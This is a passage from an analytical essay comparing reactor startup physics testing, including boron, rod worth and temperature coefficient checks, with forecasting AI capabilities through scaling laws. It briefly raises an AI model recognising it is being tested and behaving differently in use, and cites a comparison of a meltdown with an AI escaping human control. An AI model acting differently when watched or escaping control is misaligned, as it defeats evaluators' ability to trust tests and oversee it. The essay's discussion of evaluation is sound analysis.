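Entergy's *Startup and Power Escalation Report for Cycle 16* (2008) describes how Waterford 3 in Louisiana used the programme that year. Of the core's 217 assemblies, 100 were of a new design with thinner fuel rods and pellets, so the core was not a routine repeat of the previous one. The operators measured a critical boron concentration of 1,206 ppm against a prediction of 1,194 ppm. They did not measure the temperature coefficient at zero power.

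Before the reactor passed 30% power, the operators compared readings from matching positions around the core. Most were within 3% of their group's average, and the criterion was 10%, but one was 13.9% below average. The engineers found that the designers had put a different type of fuel in that position, so the three readings in the group should not have matched. This explanation is convincing because the predictions made before the test already included a deviation of about −17% there. The case also shows that a symmetry test depends on someone knowing where the design is symmetric, even though the test seems to need no prediction.

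The later power maps at 68% and 100% power met all their criteria. At full power, the measured peak was 4.8% higher than predicted, within the 10% tolerance.

The temperature coefficient measurement at power was a much weaker check than the one it replaced. The operators raised and lowered the coolant temperature by about 5°F and recorded how the power changed. They multiplied the result by a calculated power coefficient to obtain the isothermal coefficient, a step the zero-power test does not need. An error in the design code could therefore affect both the measured and predicted values at Waterford.

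The tolerance was also wider. The measured isothermal coefficient was −13.7 pcm/°F, the prediction was −11.6, and the criterion allowed a difference of 5. The actual difference of 2.1 would have slightly exceeded the tolerance of 2 pcm/°F that Surry used at zero power. A wider tolerance is reasonable for a less direct measurement, but the measurement alone cannot support the NRC's conclusion that testing at power is "just as effective" for detecting errors in the coefficient. In the passage that Westinghouse quotes, the NRC bases this conclusion on the added design requirements, because they should expose errors before the reactor operates.

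### The case for dropping the tests

Holland records the utilities' argument that plants began startup testing when physics codes were at an early stage of development. The tests provided data for checking the codes and could reveal gross errors in core design. By 2001, the utilities said, predictions from modern codes were as accurate as the measurements, provided each core was similar to the last. They also argued that measurements at power were generally at least as good at finding faults as the tests the utilities wanted to eliminate.

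The updated search supports them on rod worth. Across both searches, Westinghouse counted three problems with rod worth predictions and none with temperature coefficient predictions. It found one case in which a rod group measurement had exposed an as-built error, but that error originated in the test. For many cycles, the test had used an incorrect position for fully inserted rods, which did not match the position in the calculation.

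Westinghouse argues that the reduced programme would have dealt with the mismatch anyway, because the code's bias would already have included the differences the mismatch caused. The bias would have corrected the numbers, but such a correction can hide an error without anyone learning its cause. The bias would also have come from earlier rod worth measurements, so the example does not show that a plant could have done without those measurements.

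The tests also create opportunities for mistakes while the reactor is critical. To measure rod worth by exchange, the operators must insert rods in an unusual order and temporarily modify the rod control and core protection systems. The tests require an exemption from some normal operating limits and close coordination between the operators and a separate test team. With the reduced programme, the operators can follow their normal procedures.

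Westinghouse reports that errors involving rod worth measurements and the reactivity computer continued after 2002, causing operational problems and delays. The most widespread error was in how the subcritical rod worth measurement method processed signals from the detectors that monitor a shut-down reactor. It affected results over several cycles at numerous plants. Many of the other problems came from noisy signals or flaws in the measurement methods, so the same problem could recur at multiple plants.

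Besides causing delay, a wrong measurement could replace a correct prediction in a plant's operating instructions, because plants sometimes use measured values there instead of predicted ones. Westinghouse considers a dangerous outcome very unlikely, because the error would have to be large, in the unsafe direction and still within the test's tolerance. Plants also usually keep the predicted value when using the measured one would be less cautious.

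I think this is a good case against routine rod group measurements on familiar cores. The case against the temperature coefficient test is less clear because 31 cores had coefficients beyond the limit, although accurate predictions would probably have revealed the same problem.

### What the record cannot settle

The utilities' point about accuracy only partly answers whether to test. If a prediction and a measurement are equally accurate, the measurement adds little to the best estimate of a healthy core's rod worth. But plants also test to find out whether the core is healthy. Even an accurate prediction describes the core as designed, and will not change if a rod has lost its absorber.

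The reduced programme relies on other checks to detect such faults, and the engineers had to know which faults to look for. They started from a list in the 1997 American standard, added problems from industry experience, and arrived at 19 kinds of as-built problem. For each kind, they rated every check as good, fair or poor, based partly on past events and partly on their own judgement. The best reason to keep measuring rod worth directly is that the measurement can respond to a fault that is not on anyone's list. The record of past faults gives little evidence about this benefit, because a fault that nobody has imagined or noticed would not be in the databases.

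Westinghouse, which supplied the evaluation for Palo Verde, has an interest in finding the tests unnecessary. It developed the programme and sells related services, and its customers save time when they test less. But it also earns money from testing, because it sells the dynamic rod worth technique. The NRC reviewed the original programme, and at the 2001 meeting its staff asked for a quantitative comparison of predictions with measurements and for evidence from other manufacturers' reactors. Both requests made it harder to select evidence in the programme's favour.

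A plant that omits the measurements also depends on its new core being similar enough to past ones, so it needs criteria for similarity. One criterion at Palo Verde limits the change in the ratio of water to fuel metal to ±2%. Westinghouse notes that switching to a new fuel design, with rods 0.374 inches across instead of 0.382, would exceed this limit. The plant then could not use measurements from the previous cycle to support its predictions for the new fuel's first full use. It could still skip the tests if its predictions agreed well enough with those of an independent, qualified physics code.

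Waterford's new fuel had rods of the same reduced diameter. A plant can therefore use the reduced programme even when the fuel has changed noticeably, by using a second code in place of past measurements. Comparing the two codes is a useful check, but both can be wrong, as Duke's and Westinghouse's apparently were for one shutdown bank at Catawba.

Whether a code qualifies can also depend on how engineers calculate its uncertainty. A related NRC-approved method required the 95/95 limit for the temperature coefficient to be no more than 1.6 pcm/°F. Arizona Public Service compared two code packages against this requirement:

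| Code package | Measurements | Standard deviation (pcm/°F) | Multiplier | 95/95 limit (pcm/°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASMO/SIMULATE (newer) | 70 | 0.66 | 2.299 | 1.52 |
| DIT/ROCS (older) | 71 | 0.77 | 1.987 | 1.53 |

The two limits look almost identical, but the first uses a two-sided multiplier and the second a one-sided multiplier. With the two-sided multiplier, the older package's limit would be about 1.77 pcm/°F, which would not meet the requirement. The newer package, which Palo Verde uses, meets the requirement with either multiplier.

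The requirement matters because Palo Verde also wanted to omit another measurement. If the coefficient measured after about 40 days is within 1.6 pcm/°F of its design value, the plant does not have to repeat the measurement two-thirds of the way through the cycle. One measurement at power would then confirm the upper limit, check the lower limit and justify omitting the later test. But this measurement comes after the coefficient has passed its most positive value, since the boron concentration falls as the fuel depletes. If the adjusted prediction at startup were wrong, the plant would find out only after operating through the most demanding period.

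### A second programme, based on 3,000 measurements

Westinghouse has since developed a similar approach for a wider range of plants. Its *Alternate Rod Worth Verification (ARWV)* describes a test programme without direct rod worth measurements. Before the outage, engineers analyse the predicted worths statistically. During refuelling and startup, they combine this analysis with observations the plant would make anyway. Each core must meet conditions for using the method, and a separate study must show that the revised set of tests finds safety-significant problems at least as well as the plant's existing set.

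An industry committee endorsed the framework in 2018–2019, and the first American commercial customer received it in 2019–2020. The programme draws on the example of STAR, which plants had by then used on eleven reactors, but it is not an extension of the NRC's approval. Westinghouse first checks whether anything in a plant's licence would prevent it from adopting the method without an amendment. American rules let a plant make some changes after its own evaluation, without asking the NRC first. If adopting the method is one of those changes, the NRC may not examine the argument before the plant stops measuring.

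The first power map can also wait until 50% power if the core meets all the programme's requirements. At Surry, by contrast, that delay depended partly on good rod worth measurements.

The statistics come from more than 400 startups in six countries since the mid-1990s, with over 3,000 rod bank measurements. That is ample data for estimating a code's bias and uncertainty, although results from different codes, fuels and reactors may not belong to one statistical population.

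The data are much less informative about rare faults. The 3,000 measurements are not 3,000 independent opportunities to find one, because the seven or eight banks in a startup share the same core, code and test equipment. The number of startups is a better guide. Suppose that none of the 400 startups had a fault that only a rod worth measurement could reveal. The highest fault rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

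(1 − p)^400 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.75%

A perfect record would therefore be compatible with one such fault in about 130 startups. A fleet of 60 reactors that each refuelled every 18 months would have 40 startups a year and, at that rate, one such fault roughly every three years. The true rate is probably much lower, given how few rod worth problems the two industry searches found, but the 3,000 measurements alone cannot establish this.

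The database will also gradually become outdated, because plants that stop measuring rod worth add no new results while fuel designs, enrichments and loading patterns continue to change. The gradual trend in Krško's boron predictions was visible only because the plant kept measuring. The conditions for using the newer programme should catch large design changes, but a slow drift could stay within all of them.

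Plants could reduce this problem by measuring the rods at every fourth or fifth reload and whenever the fuel or the code changes. This would retain most of the savings and keep the record current. It would protect less well against a one-off fault, such as a batch of defective control rods, which might appear in a cycle when nobody measured.

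## What does agreement between measurement and prediction show?

Good startup test results support claims about accidents that no one tests directly, because the same design code produced both the test predictions and the values used in the accident calculations. The strength of that support depends on which errors would have made the tests fail.

### From the tests to the accidents

An accident analysis uses calculated values for the core's rod worths, temperature coefficients and power distribution. NRC reviewers check how an applicant combines these values with their uncertainties to get suitably conservative inputs. If measurements of the core match a code's predictions, the code's other results for that core are more likely to be right too. ISO uses this reasoning when it treats a power map that matches predictions as grounds for more confidence in the safety analysis and the reactivity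 control parameters, even though the map measures neither.

Inferring unmeasured values from measured ones is the weak point. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue that agreement by itself shows only that a model can predict the observed quantities under the conditions of the observations. For predictions beyond these, the model must rest on highly reliable theory, its less reliable parts must stay within the range where they have been tested, and the test results must be sensitive to the same parts of the model as the final prediction. In a design code, the reliable theory is the balance between neutrons gained and lost. The nuclear data and approximations such as Meunier's tuned heat flow between pellet and cladding are less certain.

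Oliver and colleagues use the example of a weight on a spring with a damper. The modeller fits a simple model to the motion of a mass of 1 unit, has further data for a mass of 2, and must predict the top speed of a mass of 5. In one version, the modeller also knows that the damper warms up as it moves, which should change its resistance. They consider this knowledge essential for trusting the extrapolation, because it suggests what could go wrong with the heavier mass.

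A rod ejection shows how far the startup tests meet these requirements. When a rod shoots out of the core, reactivity jumps by the rod's worth. If the jump exceeds the delayed-neutron fraction, power surges until the heated fuel lowers reactivity through the Doppler effect.

| What the outcome depends on | What the zero-power tests show about it |
|---|---|
| Worth of the ejected rod | Worths of whole rod groups, which support the calculated worth of a single rod |
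| Delayed-neutron share | Very little, because the reactivity computer takes the value as an input |
| Doppler effect | Its sum with the effect of the water, in the isothermal coefficient |

The evidence on the Doppler effect is particularly weak. At Surry in 2019, the predicted isothermal coefficient was −2.27 pcm/°F, of which the fuel contributed −1.65. A code that left out the Doppler effect would have predicted −0.62. The measured value was −1.77, so even that prediction would have been within the tolerance of 2 pcm/°F. The omission would be much more likely to show up in the later measurement of how much reactivity the core loses between zero and full power, because the fuel is far hotter at power.

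Startup tests therefore don't establish that a design code can calculate a rod ejection. Engineers and regulators accept the code for that purpose on other evidence, and the NRC expects applicants to show that the experiments they cite are relevant to the reactor being analyzed. The startup tests add evidence that the core in the vessel is the one modeled in the code. Without that evidence, even an excellent accident analysis could apply to the wrong core.

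Agreement under one set of conditions may also not hold under another. Nobre and colleagues compared the 2018 edition of the American nuclear data library with its predecessor for a single fuel rod, after setting the two equal near the start of the rod's life. Until the fuel had produced 20 gigawatt-days of heat per tonne, the 2018 edition gave a reactivity up to 80 pcm higher. By 80 gigawatt-days per tonne, it was about 600 pcm lower. Comparing the editions only on lightly used fuel would have missed this larger, opposite difference. The 2018 edition contained better physics, but the nuclear industry could not accept it for power reactors without expensive adjustments.

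### How a limit test differs

A limit test checks whether a measured value is acceptable, whether or not anyone predicted it. If a 40-tonne lorry crosses a bridge safely, the bridge can carry 40 tonnes. If the bridge also sags by the 12 mm that its designer calculated, that is some evidence for the designer's other calculations, including those for loads nobody has tried.

Reactor tests use both kinds of reasoning. In one evaluation, the NRC describes safety analyses that use calculated rod worths corrected for the code's bias, so comparing predicted and measured rod worths directly tests values the analyses use. For the moderator coefficient, the analyses instead assume a conservative value, and the measurement confirms that it was conservative.

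At Vogtle the moderator coefficient was +4.55 pcm/°F, below the limit of +7.0. If the code had predicted −3, the core would still have met the limit, but the engineers would have had good reason to distrust the code's other results. A limit test is useful because its conclusion doesn't depend on the code being right, apart from any calculated corrections in the measurement, but it shows only whether the core meets that limit.

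### What a pass is worth

Take the 50 ppm boron tolerance and a combined error with a standard deviation of 22 ppm, as in the earlier example. A healthy core passes about 97.5% of the time, and a core with an 80 ppm defect passes about 9% of the time. Suppose that before the test there is a 5% chance of such a defect, which is deliberately pessimistic. By Bayes' theorem:

chance of a defect after a pass = (0.05 × 0.09) / (0.05 × 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.975) ≈ 0.5%

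Among 1,000 such cores, 50 would have the defect and four or five of those would pass, along with about 926 of the 950 healthy ones. The same calculation for defects of other sizes, each with a 5% chance beforehand, gives:

| Effect of the defect on boron | Chance that a defective core passes | Chance of the defect after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm | 96% | 4.9% |
| 30 ppm | 81% | 4.2% |
| 50 ppm | 50% | 2.6% |
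| 80 ppm | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 ppm | 1% | 0.07% |

A pass makes a defect that shifts the boron concentration by 80 ppm ten times less likely, but it barely changes the chance of one that shifts it by 10 ppm. Although 10 ppm is only about 100 pcm of reactivity, a defect with a small effect on boron can still be dangerous. A misplaced assembly, for example, may barely change the boron concentration, so a boron result is almost useless for detecting one.

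A plant that records only "pass" loses the information in the size of the gap between measurement and prediction. Suppose the possible defect would lower the boron concentration by 80 ppm. If the measurement equals the prediction exactly, the chance of the defect falls from 5% to about 0.01%. If the measurement is 40 ppm low, the chance stays at 5%, because the result is halfway between the values expected from a healthy core and a defective one. At 45 ppm low, the core still passes, but the chance of a defect has doubled to about 10%.

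The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error had there been one. By this standard, the boron test is severe for an 80 ppm defect but barely tests for a 10 ppm one. Severity also depends on how easily a poor method could have produced the right answer. For example, a method with no physics in it could easily have matched the temperature coefficient of the second BEAVRS cycle.

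### Errors that cancel

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that a match with the data doesn't prove a model correct, because a different model could produce the same output. Two errors can also cancel, often undetectably. They conclude that observations can confirm a model of a natural system to some degree, more strongly when they are numerous and varied, but can never verify it. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) concludes that ground-water models can only be tested and invalidated.

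Nuclear physics has good examples of cancelling errors. Jezebel is a plutonium assembly at Los Alamos that physicists use to check nuclear data. *Nuclear Data Needs and Capabilities for Applications* (Bernstein, Brown et al., 2015) describes a study by Eric Bauge of a French and an American plutonium data set that gave the same k for Jezebel. Bauge replaced parts of the French set with their American counterparts, one at a time, and the calculated k shifted substantially along the way. The two sets gave the same k for very different reasons, and their agreement couldn't show whether either was right.

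In 1943, during the atomic bomb project, Robert Oppenheimer estimated that a bare sphere of uranium-235 would need a mass of 60 kg to become critical. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) compares this estimate with later results. The laboratory's 1945 calculation used much better nuclear data and gave almost the same figure, 66 ± 14 kg, while the first experiments gave 50.8 ± 2.5 kg. The two calculations agreed because the early data had overestimated how readily uranium splits and underestimated how many neutrons each fission releases, and the two errors cancelled. The better data mainly narrowed the uncertainty, which had ranged from 27 to 270 kg with the 1943 data. A comparison of the two central estimates would not show this improvement.

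Measuring several different quantities gives some protection against cancelling errors, because errors that cancel in the boron concentration may not cancel in the rod worths. Repeating the boron measurement doesn't give the same protection.

Adjusting a model to fit the data creates a similar problem. Modellers sometimes fit a model to half their data and check it against the other half. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the check usually fails at first and leads to more tuning, so the second half becomes part of the fit. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Subtracting a known bias before a startup test is also an adjustment, but the measurement can still contradict the corrected prediction. Shifting McGuire's boron curve to match the early measurements, however, guarantees agreement at that point in the cycle.

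### Errors that the design and the test share

An error can also go undetected because it affects both the measurement and the prediction, as wrong delayed-neutron data can. Agreement between supposedly separate calculations may mislead for the same reason. *Tables of Neutron Thermal Cross Sections, Westcott Factors, Resonance Integrals* (2025) warns that nuclear data libraries often contain values copied from one another. Several libraries have identical values for isotopes of curium because the values all came from versions of the Japanese library, so their agreement is not evidence that the values are correct.

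Sometimes a mismatch between measurement and prediction comes from the experiment. *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (2019) examines 18 experiments with bare, highly enriched uranium. For the spherical ones, calculations with three nuclear data libraries gave practically the same results, which differed from the measurements. The study attributes these discrepancies to differences between the real experiments and their computer models, and finds that no adjustment of the nuclear data could remove the discrepancies. Tuning the data to fit each measurement would have built the experiments' errors into the library.

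Errors that tests share limit how much further testing can achieve. Suppose a plant runs three independent tests, each as good as the boron test at detecting the 80 ppm defect. If the core passes all three, the chance of the defect falls from 5% to about 0.004%. But if one such defect in 20 comes with an error that hides it from all three tests, the chance falls only to about 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would then barely help, but a check that doesn't share the error would help more, such as having someone look at the serial numbers on the fuel.

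### Six conditions for a useful check

The reactor case suggests six conditions that a comparison of measurement with prediction should meet in any field:

1. People can measure the quantity accurately while little is at stake. Chemists can measure boron to within about 10 ppm while the core produces almost no heat, and the operators can still stop if the result is wrong.
2. Someone fixes the prediction, its expected error and the tolerance before the measurement. Otherwise a series of reasonable-looking corrections can bring almost any result into agreement.
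3. The expected error comes from similar past cases. Oppenheimer's estimate was close, but in 1943 nobody had a record of earlier critical masses from which to judge how close it should be.
4. The model that makes the prediction also supports the safety claims. Otherwise agreement is no evidence for the accident analysis.
5. Dangerous faults would move the measured value by more than the tolerance. An 80 ppm defect usually would, but a misplaced assembly might not.
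6. The object behaves in the test as it will in use, or the model accounts for the difference. A core at power has hotter fuel and more xenon than it had during the test, and the design code calculates the effects of both.

If the safety claims rest on a separate model, the measurement can still serve as a limit test. But if the tested object behaves differently in use for reasons the model leaves out, even a limit test has little value. This could happen with an AI model because, unlike a reactor core, it might recognise that operators are testing it.

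Reactors don't fully meet the conditions either. Zero-power tests are insensitive to several dangerous faults, and a new type of reactor has no similar past cases. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) note that people often define validation relative to a model's intended uses, and the same code can meet the conditions for one use and fail them for another. Meunier's first model, for example, was accurate enough for boron but not for detector readings.

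### Is a reactor a fair comparison for AI?

Many writers have compared AI with nuclear technology, and many others have objected. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Critics mainly object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, that people disagree about its risks, and that its development is fast and uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that these differences are so fundamental that policy built on the analogy is conceptually flawed.

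Much of this dispute concerns weapons and how to stop them spreading. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds AI and nuclear weapons more different than alike, but notes that both depend on finite physical inputs. This shared dependence matters to a government that wants to restrict those inputs, but it doesn't affect whether a developer can predict test results.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) reply to the critics by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power stations rather than weapons. They accept that AI has no counterpart to the centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events that weapons involve. They compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system escaping human control, either of which could cause more damage than any company could pay for. They concede that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe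 can seem less clear for AI.

According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. This answers the objections about weapons but not the most serious one for startup testing, which is that the tests depend on the physics. Similar consequences are a good reason to want a similar check for AI, but they don't make it possible. A few measured values are informative about a reactor core because a well-tested theory connects them to the values in the accident analysis. The same paper describes modern AI systems, by contrast, as often being black boxes whose emergent behaviour produces unknown unknowns.

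The objection that AI is general-purpose is also stronger here than in the debate about treaties. A power reactor has one purpose, and ISO can list five characteristics that a plant must confirm. People use one AI model for tasks as different as writing software and giving medical advice, so there is no obvious short list of measurements that would represent them all.

Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. People learn something from finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and nuclear history gives them concepts for describing the differences precisely. This defence suits the six conditions because they don't assume that an AI model resembles a reactor. Readers can use them to identify which part of the check would fail for AI and what would have to change.

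An AI developer could also use the language of reactor testing to gain credibility without having the same evidence, for example by announcing "agreement with prediction" without a known error or a tolerance fixed in advance. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* complains that people in the AI debate constantly refer to nuclear safety but resist much weaker rules than nuclear operators accept. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), which asks how nuclear plants could use AI, expects the certainty that nuclear applications require to be a challenge for traditional safety cases, the structured arguments that operators submit to regulators.

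Formal checks can mislead even in the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's system of governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. Startup tests could be misused in the same way if staff care only about meeting the tolerance.

The critics are right that the missing theory is a serious obstacle, mainly to inferring results in untested conditions from results in tested ones. Checking whether a new AI model performs as its developers expected on tasks they can measure requires much less theory. For that check, a long record of accurate predictions could partly replace a theory, as a code's record on past startups does when engineers cannot derive its errors from physics. But such a record applies only to models and tasks similar to those already in it.

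## How well can an AI model's capabilities be predicted before testing?

AI developers can predict a model's results using scaling laws, which are fitted curves based on the model's size, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. Scaling laws are not equivalent to a reactor design code. They contain no theory of what a model will learn, so confidence in them depends on how well similar curves have predicted the results of earlier models.

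### Loss and its scaling law

A large language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15, and a loss of 1.95 to about 1 in 7.

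Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute, and a power law describes the fall:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the more general form for N parameters and D tokens of training data:

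L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is proportional to N × D, and the general form reduces to the simpler one if a developer divides compute optimally between N and D.

Suppose three small training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331. These points fit the curve L = 1.7 + C^(−0.1), where L is the loss, C is compute and 1.7 is the irreducible loss. The curve predicts a loss of 2.201 for a run with 1,000 units and 1.951 for a run with a million. If the middle run had reached 2.489, only 0.005 lower, the fitted irreducible loss would rise from 1.70 to 1.85, and the two predictions would become 2.212 and 2.004. This small error shifts the prediction by about 0.01 at ten times the compute of the largest run, and by about 0.05 at 10,000 times.

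Lourie, Cho and their co-workers found this problem in real fits. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. The laws extrapolated well to that size, but beyond it, fits to different samples of runs diverged because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Small models were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers could not fit a reliable law with only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one.

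### GPT-4's advance predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to predict a large model's performance in advance. The company fitted the power law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, it used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without using partial results from the run. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

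OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Before training finished, the company registered predictions based only on information available before it began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and says the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This exception is surprising because the smaller models solved those problems most often and so provided the most data.

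This was a real prediction, but the method only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore cannot predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail. OpenAI also gives an example where extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

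### Why a good loss prediction may not predict a score

Loss matters less to users than downstream performance, a model's score on tasks people care about. Developers often predict this score in two steps: they predict the loss from compute, then convert it to a score with a second curve fitted to earlier models. The second curve is often S-shaped because scores start near chance and level off near a maximum.

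The second step can magnify an error in the first. Suppose the score follows this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − 2.0)))

A loss of 1.951 then gives a score of 73%, and a loss of 2.004 gives 48%. The 0.005 error in one small run from the earlier example shifts the predicted score by 25 percentage points. The curve here is deliberately steep, and the same error would shift the score much less on a flatter part of it.

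Scoring rules can also turn steady progress into a sudden jump. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a pass rate by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a correct answer. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model must get every one right, the pass rate changes like this:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
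|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 61% |

At a pass rate of 0.5%, a model that tries 100 such problems once each has a 60% chance of solving none. Its developers would then see no improvement over a much weaker model, even though the probability of each correct token had been rising. They can detect some of that improvement by sampling many answers to each problem. The derivation assumes that all tokens improve at the same rate and that one correct answer is much more likely than any other. These assumptions are more realistic for a short calculation than for an essay.

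Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a small model assigns 30% to the right answer and 25% to one wrong answer, while a larger model assigns them 35% and 40%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, but it chooses the wrong one. To predict the score, developers would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

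The relationship between loss and score also depends on the data used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores on a conversational question-answering test sooner. The order reversed for the same models and test when they measured loss on programming code.

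According to the 2026 study of small models, two models with the same loss have similar capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if their size or architecture differs. This relationship does not hold when the data changes, which seriously limits its use for prediction because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model.

### How accurate are predictions of scores?

Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment to see how often scores followed a simple law. On 18 of them (39%), the score was close to a linear function of a transformed loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

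The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit, not the share of predictions that come true. This share also depends on the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one experiment but followed a clean law in another. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one experiment because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared when a wider range of models was tested. A missing trend can therefore be a fault of the experiment, but developers cannot assume that a law for one setup will hold in another.

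Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained better results by predicting scores directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If tenfold more compute raises Q from 40% to 60%, the formula gives α = 0.25 and predicts 73% for a further 6.7-fold increase. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Across 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on grade-school maths problems.

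This is good evidence that scores can be predictable when the data, architecture and ratio of tokens to parameters stay fixed. The direct law also extrapolated better than the two-step method, so loss is not always a useful intermediate step. But the published table gives average absolute errors, which do not show whether the predictions were consistently too high or too low. A startup engineer would need to know that to correct for bias. Others could calculate it from the results the researchers have released.

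How far ahead such laws can predict also depends on the task. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of maths pass rates on Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. Predictions from compute were reliable for the model trained with the most compute only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of that compute. Even then, −ln(pass rate) was off by roughly 10%, so a true pass rate of 50% might be predicted as anything from 47% to 54%. OpenAI's coding prediction succeeded across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but that does not establish how far other developers can safely extrapolate.

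*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on the records of 144 pretraining runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model being trained assigns to individual tokens, then predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped laws based on average loss, even though the researchers gave those laws the true future loss.

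These errors need a baseline, just as the boron predictions for BEAVRS did. Hu and colleagues also tried always predicting a task's average score from past runs:

| Task | Always predict the average | S-shaped law | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
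| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

On MMLU, the S-shaped law was hardly better than predicting the average, so its error of 3.6 points is much less impressive than it seems. NeuNeu did substantially better on HellaSwag, but its predictions for BoolQ were still poor.

NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The range that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%, which is close to what an engineer would want before setting a tolerance. Its inputs include the early part of the run it is predicting, so its predictions are more like McGuire's boron curve after engineers had shifted it to match early measurements than like the original prediction. Developers can use it to detect that a run is going off course, but they cannot use it before training begins.

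Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better predictor of performance than loss on ordinary text. They gave models worked solutions to hard problems and measured how well each model predicted the solution token by token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step. For 18 models from six families, a combination of these measures ranked the models by performance on unseen tasks with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

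The method needs the model's probabilities, so it works on a finished model. It is useful when the real test takes many resources, but it replaces one measurement with another that takes fewer. The researchers also used it during training to predict scores over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of other methods. This is closer to predicting in advance, though it still starts with checkpoints from the same run.

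### Training after pretraining

Companies rarely release a pretrained model without further training. They train it to follow instructions and increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces successful attempts. This further training can greatly change the model's score without changing its pretraining compute.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that further training can achieve after a given amount of pretraining. Using results from about 7,000 models, they fitted a curve that 98% of scores should fall below, then checked whether this held for later models. On four of six tasks, at most 4% of later models scored above the curve, compared with the intended 2%. On hard maths problems, later models kept exceeding the curve.

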